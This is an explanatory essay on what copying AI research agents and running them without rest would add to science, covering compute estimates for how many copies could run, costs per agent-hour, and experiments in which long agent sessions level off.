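# Copying AI researchers and running them without rest: what it adds to research and where it stops helping

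## What is the claim that AI researchers could be copied and run without rest?

Several writers argue that once an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do the work of a good researcher, copies of it working day and night would form a workforce that no university or company could hire, and science would speed up enormously. Trained researchers are scarce, but an AI system is a computer file run on machines, so its owner can start a second copy, or a millionth, without training it again. AI systems already do parts of a researcher's work, such as writing and running code, searching papers, suggesting experiments and drafting proofs. Critics mostly accept that there could be many copies but doubt how much they would add, because many steps in research have to wait for earlier ones and a few people seem to make most of the important discoveries.

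### Why human research labour is scarce

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) put the time needed to produce a human researcher at close to two or even three decades from birth, depending on the type of work. He also cited an estimate that raising a child in the United States costs between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over 18 years, not including university. Every new researcher has to start this process from the beginning. A retiring chemist can pass on what she knows only by teaching it, and her students need years to absorb it.

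Working hours set another limit. A full-time researcher, at forty hours a week for fifty weeks, works 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, which is less than a quarter.

Outstanding people are even scarcer. In *The Duplicator* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote that much of the economy depends on people who are hard to replace. He described them as overbooked, with large staffs that exist mainly to save their time. His example from science is Jennifer Doudna, a biologist who won a Nobel Prize in 2020 for helping to invent the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A university with money can hire more biologists, but they could not easily replace her.

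### What it means to copy a model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021) explains training with the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero begins with random moves. After each game, the training procedure slightly strengthens or weakens connections inside the network, so that positions that tended to lead to a win become associated with winning. This takes a huge number of games, but once training is over, the program plays well every time anyone runs it.

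Language models, the systems behind today's AI assistants, go through a similar process with text. They read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in tokens and produces new ones, and its weights normally don't change. A copy here means one running instance of a model, and all copies of a model start with the same weights. An agent is a copy that can act over many steps, for example by running code, searching or messaging other agents.

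An AI model needs to be trained only once, however many copies then run inference. Suppose that training costs T and running one copy for a year costs r. Then N copies cost T + N × r for the year, or T/N + r each. As N grows, each copy's share of the training cost approaches zero. Human researchers must each be educated separately. If educating one researcher costs e and her yearly salary is w, then N new researchers cost N × (e + w) in their first year, or e + w each, regardless of N.

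The economist Robin Hanson made this point about "ems", hypothetical software emulations of human brains. He told Gizmodo that anyone who trained one em in law could copy it and get a billion equally skilled lawyers.

Each copy still has the running cost r, because it needs computer chips for as long as it works. Sotala compared the way hardware limits a population of digital minds to the way food and medicine limit a human one. The number of copies that the available chips could support depends on quantities that have changed a great deal since he wrote.

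### Four advantages, and the quality of each mind

People who write about copied AI researchers often treat several advantages as one. It helps to separate these advantages because they have different causes and limits.

The most obvious advantage is the number of copies. If one model can read a paper and design a follow-up experiment, a thousand copies can do so for a thousand papers.

Copies can also work longer hours. Sotala listed procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue and burnout among the human problems that a digital mind might escape. For an emulated human, he described a procedure taken from the researcher Carl Shulman: copy the mind while it is rested and motivated, delete the copy when it tires, and replace it with the rested version. An AI built from scratch might not need this, since it could be designed without boredom.

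Speed of thought is a separate advantage from copying and working without rest. A mind that ran at twice human speed would have two seconds of thinking time for every second on the clock. Sotala pointed out that even a 10% difference gives the faster mind more than an extra month over a year. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the speed of AI at roughly 10 to 100 times that of humans. He based this on the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Those figures measure how fast a model handles text, not how fast it finishes a research project. Amodei added that the physical world or slow software might hold the model back.

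Copies could also share what they learn. Every copy starts with whatever training put into the weights. Sotala imagined going further, with self-contained "skill modules" that one mind would master and then share with all the rest. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, described a version closer to current systems in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell noted that new copies can begin with the same weights and the same working text, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. But when a copy of a language model works something out, the result normally stays in the text of that session and doesn't change the weights. Other copies benefit only if somebody passes them the notes or the developer trains the model again.

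Copying a researcher does not improve the quality of each mind. If a mediocre chemist cannot see why an experiment failed, a copy with the same information probably won't see it either. Amodei's optimistic case assumes that the copies are brilliant to begin with. Ramez Naam, a futurist who is sceptical of many of the larger claims about AI, observed in a 2026 essay on large groups of agents that the intelligence of each mind is a crucial part of Amodei's premise.

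### How the idea developed

Sotala's paper surveys what would let digital minds become more powerful than humanity. He counted copyability among the "co-operative" advantages, along with better communication and the sharing of skills. He argued for the advantage of copying mostly on economic grounds. A human takes decades to become productive, while a digital mind can multiply at no cost beyond the hardware. Following Hanson, he expected owners to keep making copies until the wage a copy could earn fell to the cost of the machine running it. Copies with the same goals might also co-operate without the free-riding that weakens large human groups. The research he discussed was on the minds themselves. A digital mind could make thousands or even millions of copies, alter each one slightly, test them over a long period and keep the alterations that helped.

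He cited Amdahl's law, a formula for how much extra processors speed up a computation, and warned that several orders of magnitude more computing power might yield only a modest gain in speed. He added that the extra processors could still let a mind solve a larger problem in the same time. He also observed that human organisations already gain some parallel power by adding people, but become less efficient as they grow.

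According to the online reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its builders can improve it by adding more or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that no number of humans could do in practice, however long they took.

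Copying mainly contributes to collective superintelligence. Bostrom noted that owners could duplicate digital minds at will, that the copies could have well-aligned goals, and that some kinds of AI could share memories. He thought collective superintelligence would be especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. He also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a large enough collective might invent something cleverer than any of its members. This step matters to anyone who hopes that numbers can substitute for quality, but it works only if the collective is capable of that invention.

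The reading guide compares speeding up one person with adding more people, using the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten people searching at once would finish only a bit sooner than one, depending on how much their luck varied and whether they found a clever way to divide the search.

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* uses a thought experiment about a machine that instantly copies adults, with their skills and memories intact, to argue that copying people could speed up science and economic growth. Some copies of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna could pursue the ideas she has no time for, and others could move into physics, chemistry or computer science. His larger argument rests on a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the higher output supports more people. In his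 account, the loop stopped when richer societies no longer had more children, and cheap copying would restart it. The world economy, which had been doubling every few decades, might then double every year or even every month.

Karnofsky adds in a footnote that a growing population speeds up progress only if it grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, because early ideas are easier to find than later ones. Much of the later debate depends on this condition.

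He then applied the argument to AI. He used the name PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for any AI system or set of systems that could do everything humans now do to advance science. Such systems could make copies of themselves, including temporary ones, and run them at different speeds. A companion essay on simulated people, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, describes a use for temporary copies. A digital person could make hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful copy and multiply it. This is a form of search, and it helps only where somebody can tell which copy did best.

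Karnofsky's argument depends on AI taking over all of the work. In a later post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called this the weakest part of his case because AI might automate only 99% of what scientific progress requires. The remaining 1% could then delay everything else.

Amodei gave the idea its best-known phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work on its own for hours, days or weeks. He said a developer could reuse the machines that trained the model to run millions of copies of it, a number that matched the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. The copies could work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as humans do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. He repeated the definition in January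 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) reported that he asked readers there to imagine a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

Between 2012 and 2026, the claim shifted from minds that might exist in some later decade to a kind of system already on sale, and it came to include a date. The reasoning has changed less. Each author assumes a mind good enough to do research and then asks what follows from copying it, so the essays explain why copies might matter but don't measure what copies achieve.

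### The case that numbers add little

How much extra workers help depends on how much of the work can be done at the same time. Suppose a bakery has an order for a hundred cakes. A hundred bakers with a hundred ovens can finish in about the time one baker needs for one cake. This work is parallel, meaning that nobody has to wait for anybody else. Making a single cake is mostly serial, because a baker has to mix the batter before baking it and let the cake cool before icing it. Ninety-nine more bakers would not finish that cake much sooner. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is called the serial depth of a project, and it sets a minimum time however many people join.

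Research includes both parallel and serial work, and Trammell argued that economists' usual models of automated research leave out the serial part. His example is doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Trammell saw another problem in how ideas differ from goods. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but when two research teams do the same work, the second team's discovery is a duplicate and worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only as far as somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. This is especially hard with copies of one model, because they share the same biases. Trammell suggested that quantum mechanics might have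 advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. He still expected automated research to speed up innovation greatly in many fields, but he objected to the assumption that the gains continue without limit as the number of researchers rises.

The other half of the opposing case is about rare insight. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that there is one Einstein per generation, regardless of population. By the commenter's own count, based on four lists of significant advances, the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. A physicist in the same thread attributed this to problems getting harder. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple and earned a Nobel Prize, while publishable work a few years later required stacking several flawless layers with great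 precision. He also said that if numbers hardly mattered, science should be able to shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep its present pace, which he doubted. This was a forum argument, and the count came without published data, so it is better evidence of what people disagree about than of who is right. The history also doesn't quite fit the case of copies, because science grew by taking in people of varying ability, whereas the proposal is to copy exceptional researchers.

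Amodei agrees that insight is concentrated in a few people, but he concludes that adding more such people would speed up research. He guessed that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but it took 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes. He argued that more people able to see such connections could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more, and that most of the discoveries do not depend on one another. Naam thinks this overestimates the benefit of adding researchers. In his reading of the experiments so far, more agents get through many problems faster but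 help much less with harder problems. The dispute is partly about what some researchers call taste, the skill of choosing which problems and ideas are worth pursuing.

The two camps are closer than they sound. Amodei forecast 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual rate, and was very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one. He wrote that experiments take time and that scientists have to repeat them in sequence to learn what they cannot work out by logic alone. He imagined a workforce of millions, each thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed. If that workforce speeds up progress only tenfold, then even the most prominent advocate of copied researchers expects most of their extra labour to go into waiting, duplicated work or problems that more thought cannot solve.

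## How many copies could be run, and what would they cost?

Whether a developer could run millions of copies, as Amodei expected, comes down to a division. A stock of chips can produce only so many tokens per second, and each copy uses some of them:

number of copies = tokens per second from all the chips ÷ tokens per second used by one copy

A cluster that produces a million tokens per second could run 20,000 copies if each of them writes 50 tokens per second.

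### From chips to copies

Engineers count a chip's work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A model needs about two FLOP per token for every weight it uses, and many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, uses 50 billion to 300 billion weights per token. That makes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing the FLOP that the chips deliver each second by the FLOP per token gives the first number in the formula.

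Chips run language models at far less than their advertised speed, and Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% of it. Memory is a large part of the reason. Before a chip produces the next token, it has to fetch the model's weights and the stored results of everything the copy has read and written so far. An agent that has worked through a large body of code has more of these results to store, so it takes up more memory and slows the chip down. The memory can fill up while the processors still have spare capacity, a limit that *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes as extremely important for agents.

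This worked example uses the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle and a model like Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, the data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.

1. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the estimate is that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from such a model. The low figure is for requests that carry long texts and the high one for short texts.
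2. The world had just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported. New Carlisle's 700,000 would be about 4.7% of that, and a proportional share of the tokens is 23 million to 930 million per second.
3. Epoch AI put human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. This is about 8 tokens per second. A copy that runs at ten times human speed, the bottom of Amodei's range, would use about 83.
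4. Dividing the second result by the third gives between 280,000 and 11 million copies.

At human speed, the same data centre could run ten times as many copies. The example assumes that the chips are average, that all of them run a single model, and that every copy writes without a pause. Real agents often wait for a program to finish. A waiting agent leaves processing time for others but usually still occupies memory.

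The low end of the range is more realistic for research, because agents work with long texts, which they mostly reread. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reported that stored text made up more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Rereading stored text costs much less than processing new text, but the text has to stay in memory.

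The capacity to run agents is growing faster than raw computing power because newer chips have more and faster memory. Counting all chips sold to date, capacity rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The Russian news site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the details. The index behind the capacity figure measures how many requests a chip can serve at once when each carries 262,000 tokens of stored text and adds about 1,000 new ones. When Epoch AI checked the index with a real model, one of Nvidia's newest chips, the GB300, produced only about half the calculated output, so such estimates can easily be off by a factor of two even when every chip count is right.

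### Why the training chips can run so many copies

Amodei's idea of reusing the training machines works because training takes far more computing power than running one copy.

The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer used the same amount of computation to run a model at 300 billion FLOP per token, it would get about 1.7 quadrillion tokens. A person who thinks through 240,000 tokens a day gets through 60 million in a year of 250 working days, so the total would equal about 28 million years of full-time human thinking, measured by volume alone. The true figure would be lower, since chips generally do less useful work per second when they run a model than when they train one.

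People were making this argument when models were much smaller. A speaker quoted in *Counting AGIs* said that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each at 10 words per second, and that the chips used to train GPT-4's successor would allow even more.

### The published estimates

Published estimates range from hundreds of thousands of copies to billions, mainly because they count different things.

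To work out how many human working days OpenAI's chips could supply each day, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens they could process. It thought 44% of the company's computing capacity, or about 480,000 H100-equivalents, went to running models. That capacity could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for 10 trillion to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens. As a check, Epoch multiplied ChatGPT's estimated 4 billion daily messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other customers. This gave 20 trillion tokens a day, and Epoch settled on 19 trillion.

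The difficult part was deciding how many tokens make up a day's work. At the human thinking rate of 240,000 tokens a day, there would be about 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 often needs more. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for something that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day then takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the number of workers to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It called the calculation speculative and limited it to tasks that the models can already do. Dividing the same computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common guess for the human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers.

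A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, counted running sessions instead. High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make, so they used projected shipments of it from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many GB300s could be built, then multiplied by the number of agents one chip can serve. For the best models, the result is 33 million to 171 million agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, Li and Bye got about 1.9 billion. These totals cover new chips worldwide, and slow construction of data centres could delay reaching them.

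AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027, a single leading company would run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. That is as much thinking as about 50 million copies would do at human speed. The copies would use only 6% of the company's computing power, mostly on chips made for running models. The forecast assumes that models will be much more efficient by then, so knowing how many chips the company owns would not be enough to confirm the forecast.

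| Estimate | Chips counted | What one unit means | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker in *Counting AGIs* | Those used to train GPT-4 | A copy writing 10 words per second | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | One human working day of tokens, every day | 7 million |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's, end of 2027 | A copy thinking at 50 times human speed | 1 million |
| Li and Bye | All those that memory shipped in 2025–2027 allows | One session running without a break | 33–171 million, or 1.9 billion with a cheaper model |

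All of these numbers come from dividing computing capacity by the amount each copy uses, rather than from observing copies do research. By every estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent a workforce much larger than today's. Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI companies together had on the order of 10,000 employees, including non-researchers. The low end of its interval for the number of copies, 400,000, is 40 times that.

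### More copies, faster copies, longer thinking or a larger model

On a fixed stock of chips, a developer has to choose what to spend the tokens on. Let F be the FLOP that the chips deliver per second, c the FLOP per token and s the tokens per second of one copy. Then the number of copies is

N = F ÷ (c × s)

A model that uses twice as many weights per token doubles c and halves the number of copies. Doubling the speed of each copy also cuts the number by at least half, and usually by more. A chip works most efficiently when it fetches the weights once and uses them for many copies together, and serving fewer copies at a higher speed loses some of that saving. This matters enough to chip buyers that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, built a benchmark around how many agents a system can serve at a speed users will accept. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*,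 the company reports total output per megawatt of power, per chip and per dollar of hourly rent.

If each copy thinks longer, using ten times as many tokens on a problem before answering, the same number of copies can run but they finish a tenth as many problems in the same time.

The choice between a larger model and more copies is the hardest to settle with arithmetic. Li and Bye's figures imply that a developer could run between 11 and 58 DeepSeek agents for each agent built on a leading model. The value of that trade depends on whether the weaker agents can do the work at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected that the usual economic models treat many weak researchers as a replacement for a strong one. Those models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development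 of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli found this implausible and distinguished better efficiency, which gives more research per chip and so works like adding copies, from better capability, which lets the copies do tasks they could not do before.

### Copies and experiments use the same chips

AI researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas by training models and measuring the results. These experiments also need chips, and a chip that is running a copy cannot run an experiment at the same time.

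Running the copies may take fewer chips than running their experiments. In the New Carlisle example, a thousand copies at ten times human speed need about 60 chips if their texts are short and about 2,500 if they are long. If each copy designs one small experiment a day, and each experiment uses eight chips for a day, the experiments need 8,000 chips. Another thousand copies would produce another thousand designs a day, but the laboratory would need more chips to test them. It could instead use the extra thinking to select experiments more carefully or plan smaller ones, which would save some of the compute used for experiments.

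Little is publicly known about how laboratories divide their chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat computing power for copies and computing power for experiments as separate inputs. They list as one of the biggest unknowns how research spending is split between people, data, experiments and running models, and they ask companies to publish this split. Total spending is better known. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

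OpenAI surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median answer among 101 people was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a typical researcher would rather run fewer experiments than work without agents. OpenAI had also warned in September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast its experiments can run.

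### What one laboratory runs now

OpenAI measures its use of agents in "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of continuous work by one agent. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day a human researcher worked, Free Press Journal reported. By October the figure was 5.7, up from 0.5 earlier, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). More than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least 16.

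Spending has risen even faster. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports a median of $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Over the same month, daily use at the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000.

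This is still far below what the chips could support. If all 10,000 employees in Epoch AI's count used agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do, they would use 57,000 agent-workdays a day. That is less than 1% of the 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI thought OpenAI alone could supply in 2025. Agent-workdays and digital workers are not quite the same unit, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference. Most of those chips serve paying customers. Researchers also have to find work for their agents and check the results, which limits how many they can use.

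OpenAI occasionally runs many more agents on one project. Its attempt on several famous mathematical problems in September 2026 used about 300 billion output tokens, including about 130 billion on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI used an unreleased model whose costs are unknown.

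### An agent's hour and a researcher's hour

In the simplest comparison, agents cost much less than human engineers. Epoch AI considered a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour, at a cost of 50 to 100 dollars. GPT-5 would need 100,000 to 1 million tokens for the same task, which would cost 1 to 10 dollars at 10 dollars per million tokens.

The best models of 2026 are more expensive. Willison's figure implies that GPT-6 Astra costs 50 dollars per million output tokens. If it needed as many tokens as GPT-5, the same task would cost 5 to 50 dollars. At OpenAI, dividing the median researcher's 2,400 dollars of usage by 5.7 agent-workdays of eight hours gives about 53 dollars per agent-hour. The average is probably higher, because the heaviest users spend much more than the median. So at list prices an hour of a leading agent costs about as much as an hour of an engineer, though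 the agent may get much more done in that time. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price.

Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. An index of what customers pay for tokens fell from over $2 per million in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. OpenAI's researchers still ran up higher bills over the same months because they used far more agent work.

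Cost per hour is also the wrong measure if the agent fails. Let a be the cost of one attempt, v the cost of having a person check it, and p the chance of success. If each attempt is independent, a successful result costs on average

(a + v) ÷ p

OpenAI estimated that its agents complete 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents cost 5 to 50 dollars for each human hour replaced, an attempt at a six-hour task costs 30 to 300 dollars. If an engineer then spends an hour checking each attempt, that adds 50 to 100 dollars. At a 35% success rate, each success costs roughly 230 to 1,140 dollars, compared with 300 to 600 for an engineer who does the whole task. The agents' cost advantage is mostly gone, and whether they save money depends on how long checking takes. An hour may be too little, since TechRadar reported that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that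 need substantial human correction.

The formula also makes the agents look better than they are, because it assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Success depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. If an agent lacks a skill that a task requires, it will keep failing no matter how many cheap attempts it makes.

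A job is also more than a set of separate tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real work from its own staff. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so for work at that standard there was not yet an agent whose hourly cost could be compared with a person's.

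## What does working without rest add?

An agent that runs all year works 8,760 hours, about 4.4 times the 2,000 hours a full-time researcher works, before counting any difference in speed. Working through the night accounts for a factor of 3, and working weekends and holidays accounts for most of the rest. An agent that also worked at ten times human speed would do about 44 researcher-years of work in one year.

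The full factor applies only to work that would otherwise wait for a person. Suppose each experiment takes two hours, and somebody has to look at the result before starting the next. A researcher can run four in a working day, or 1,000 a year, while an agent can run 4,380 a year. If each experiment takes sixteen hours, the researcher can start one every evening and read the result in the morning. She runs about 250 a year and the agent about 550, so the agent's advantage shrinks to a little over a factor of two. With experiments that last a week, the advantage almost disappears.

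A laboratory can work through the night by hiring people in shifts, but each shift has to explain its work to the next. A single agent needs no handover because it can keep a whole project in one session, which is the running record of messages, code and results that it rereads as it works. The factor of 4.4 assumes that the hundredth hour of a session is worth as much as the first, but several experiments from 2026 suggest that it is usually worth less.

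### Long sessions flatten out

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, gave agents four tasks. In each, the agent proposes a solution, a program scores it automatically, and the agent uses the score to decide what to try next. Two of the tasks were puzzles, one from a programming contest about drawing rectangles on a grid and the other about finding routes. In the third, the agent wrote a program to run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. In the fourth, it worked on a script that trains a small language model for five minutes.

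All the agents used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers compared one agent in a continuous session with four agents working separately and with a team of four that could read each other's solutions. Three times during each run, the researchers cleared the team's sessions and files and restarted all four agents from the best solution so far. Each setup had the same total budget and ran three times per task. The table gives the average final results.

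| Task and budget | Measure | One agent | Four separate agents | Team of four, with clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest puzzle, $20 | Thousands of points, higher is better | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Processor program, $40 | Clock cycles, lower is better | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Route puzzle, $20 | Score, higher is better | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Model training, $20 | Prediction error, lower is better | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

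Four separate agents beat a single agent on three of the tasks, but their progress also slowed. On the contest puzzle, the second half of their budget improved the average result by only 1.2%.

The agents in the last column both shared solutions and had their sessions cleared. To test clearing alone, Tan and colleagues took runs of the contest puzzle whose scores had levelled off and gave each agent 30 more proposals, either in the same session or after clearing. The single agent gained 1.6% by continuing and 4.5% after clearing, the four separate agents 1.9% and 7.0%, and the team 1.4% and 9.2%. Clearing also cost little more than half as much as continuing, because an agent in a long session rereads it at every step. The results varied a lot between runs (the team's 9.2% has a standard deviation of 6.9), and the test covered only one task and one model.

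The records show that the agents began the contest puzzle by changing about 100 lines of code at a time. As its session grew, the single agent made smaller changes, and by the fourth dollar of spending it was changing only a few lines. On the processor task, the single agents produced no new solution in 532 of 763 turns, and those turns used two thirds of the money. In 531 of them, the agent changed nothing and said it could not improve further. One agent wrote that it had reached "the practical limit" at 1,710 cycles, but it later reached 1,644, and the team with clearing reached 1,077.

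The later hours were less productive than the first ones, even with clearing. After each restart, the agents made larger changes for a while and then smaller ones again. On the contest puzzle, the first clearing raised the average score by 11.2% and the third by 1.7%. The researchers expected this because improvement gets harder as a solution approaches the best possible one.

### Agents that stop working but keep running

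In a more extreme case, agents went on using tokens for most of a run without improving their result. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran CORAL, an existing automated research system, to speed up a program for a graphics chip. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. The agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they made no tool calls, so they ran no code and edited no files. Restarting them did not help because CORAL resumed their old conversations, in which they had already decided to stop. This was one run of one system, so it does not establish a typical rate.

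Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to store the project's history outside the agents. An ordinary program, the harness, records every solution and its score. In each round, it gives an "Advisor" agent an empty session, the best solution so far and a summary of what earlier experiments found. The summary separates ideas that failed on their merits from attempts that crashed. The Advisor then assigns a specific experiment to each of several "Workers". A Worker receives only its assignment, its current solution and the result of its last trial, and the harness clears its session after every trial. When the Advisor sends a Worker in a new direction, the Worker may keep developing the new idea even if it scores worse at first.

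On the same processor task that Tan and colleagues used, three runs of this system averaged 1,112 cycles after a billion tokens, compared with 1,276 for the best of three rival systems. It matched that rival's final result after 68 million tokens. In one full run, the researchers let the Workers read everything the others had done, and the result worsened to 1,336 cycles. The same change had added only 5 to 11 cycles in short tests of 100 million tokens, so the harm from extra reading may build up slowly. Most of the other comparisons used a single run, and every task had an automatic score.

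How much the later hours added depended on the task. They added little on the processor task, where the system, using a single Worker, cut the cycle count from 147,734 to 1,151 in 27.5 hours and to 1,109 after another 70 hours. On four large programming projects, each run once with three Workers, scores kept rising after the first quarter of the token budget. One project's score rose from 15 at that point to 45 at the end.

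### Agents and people over short and long budgets

People often do better with more time on a problem. METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared human experts with the best AI agents of the time on seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

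Agents have improved a great deal since then, but newer comparisons show a similar pattern over longer periods. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with past entrants in a programming contest that lasted many days. The agents improved quickly but levelled off within about a day. The contestants kept improving, even though they presumably stopped to sleep, and the ten best overtook the agents within days. The comparison somewhat favours people because it uses the contest's top finishers, who are unlikely to include entrants who gave up early.

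Liu and colleagues also measured when a long session stops being worthwhile, by comparing it with starting afresh many times and keeping the best attempt. If a group of ten people and one other person each make one attempt, the best of the eleven comes from the group with a probability of 10/11, or odds of ten to one. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, those odds correspond to a 400-point lead. So keeping the best of many independent attempts gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in computing, whatever the task.

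Four commercial agents worked on fourteen problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. They often beat this rate at first, but all of them later fell below it. On a puzzle about packing shapes, one agent fell below it after 38 million tokens. The researchers therefore split a budget of 100 million tokens among three sessions. The best of the three rated 264 points above one long session, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points above the best of ten short ones. An agent on this task needed a fairly long session to develop an idea, but after that it did better to start over.

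METR has since measured the same pattern in dollars. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that volunteers spend about $2,500 worth of effort for each 1% they cut from the training time of a small language model. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. The most successful, Opus 4.8, cut training time by about 1.5%. METR estimated that agents and people are equally cost-effective at a budget between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, and that people are cheaper above that budget. The estimate of human effort is very uncertain, and stronger models have appeared since.

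### Why the later hours yield less

One explanation is that the accumulated conversation holds the agent back. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, tested this on eleven tasks by clearing an agent's conversation at intervals while keeping all its files, including its programs and results. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the old conversation was part of the problem.

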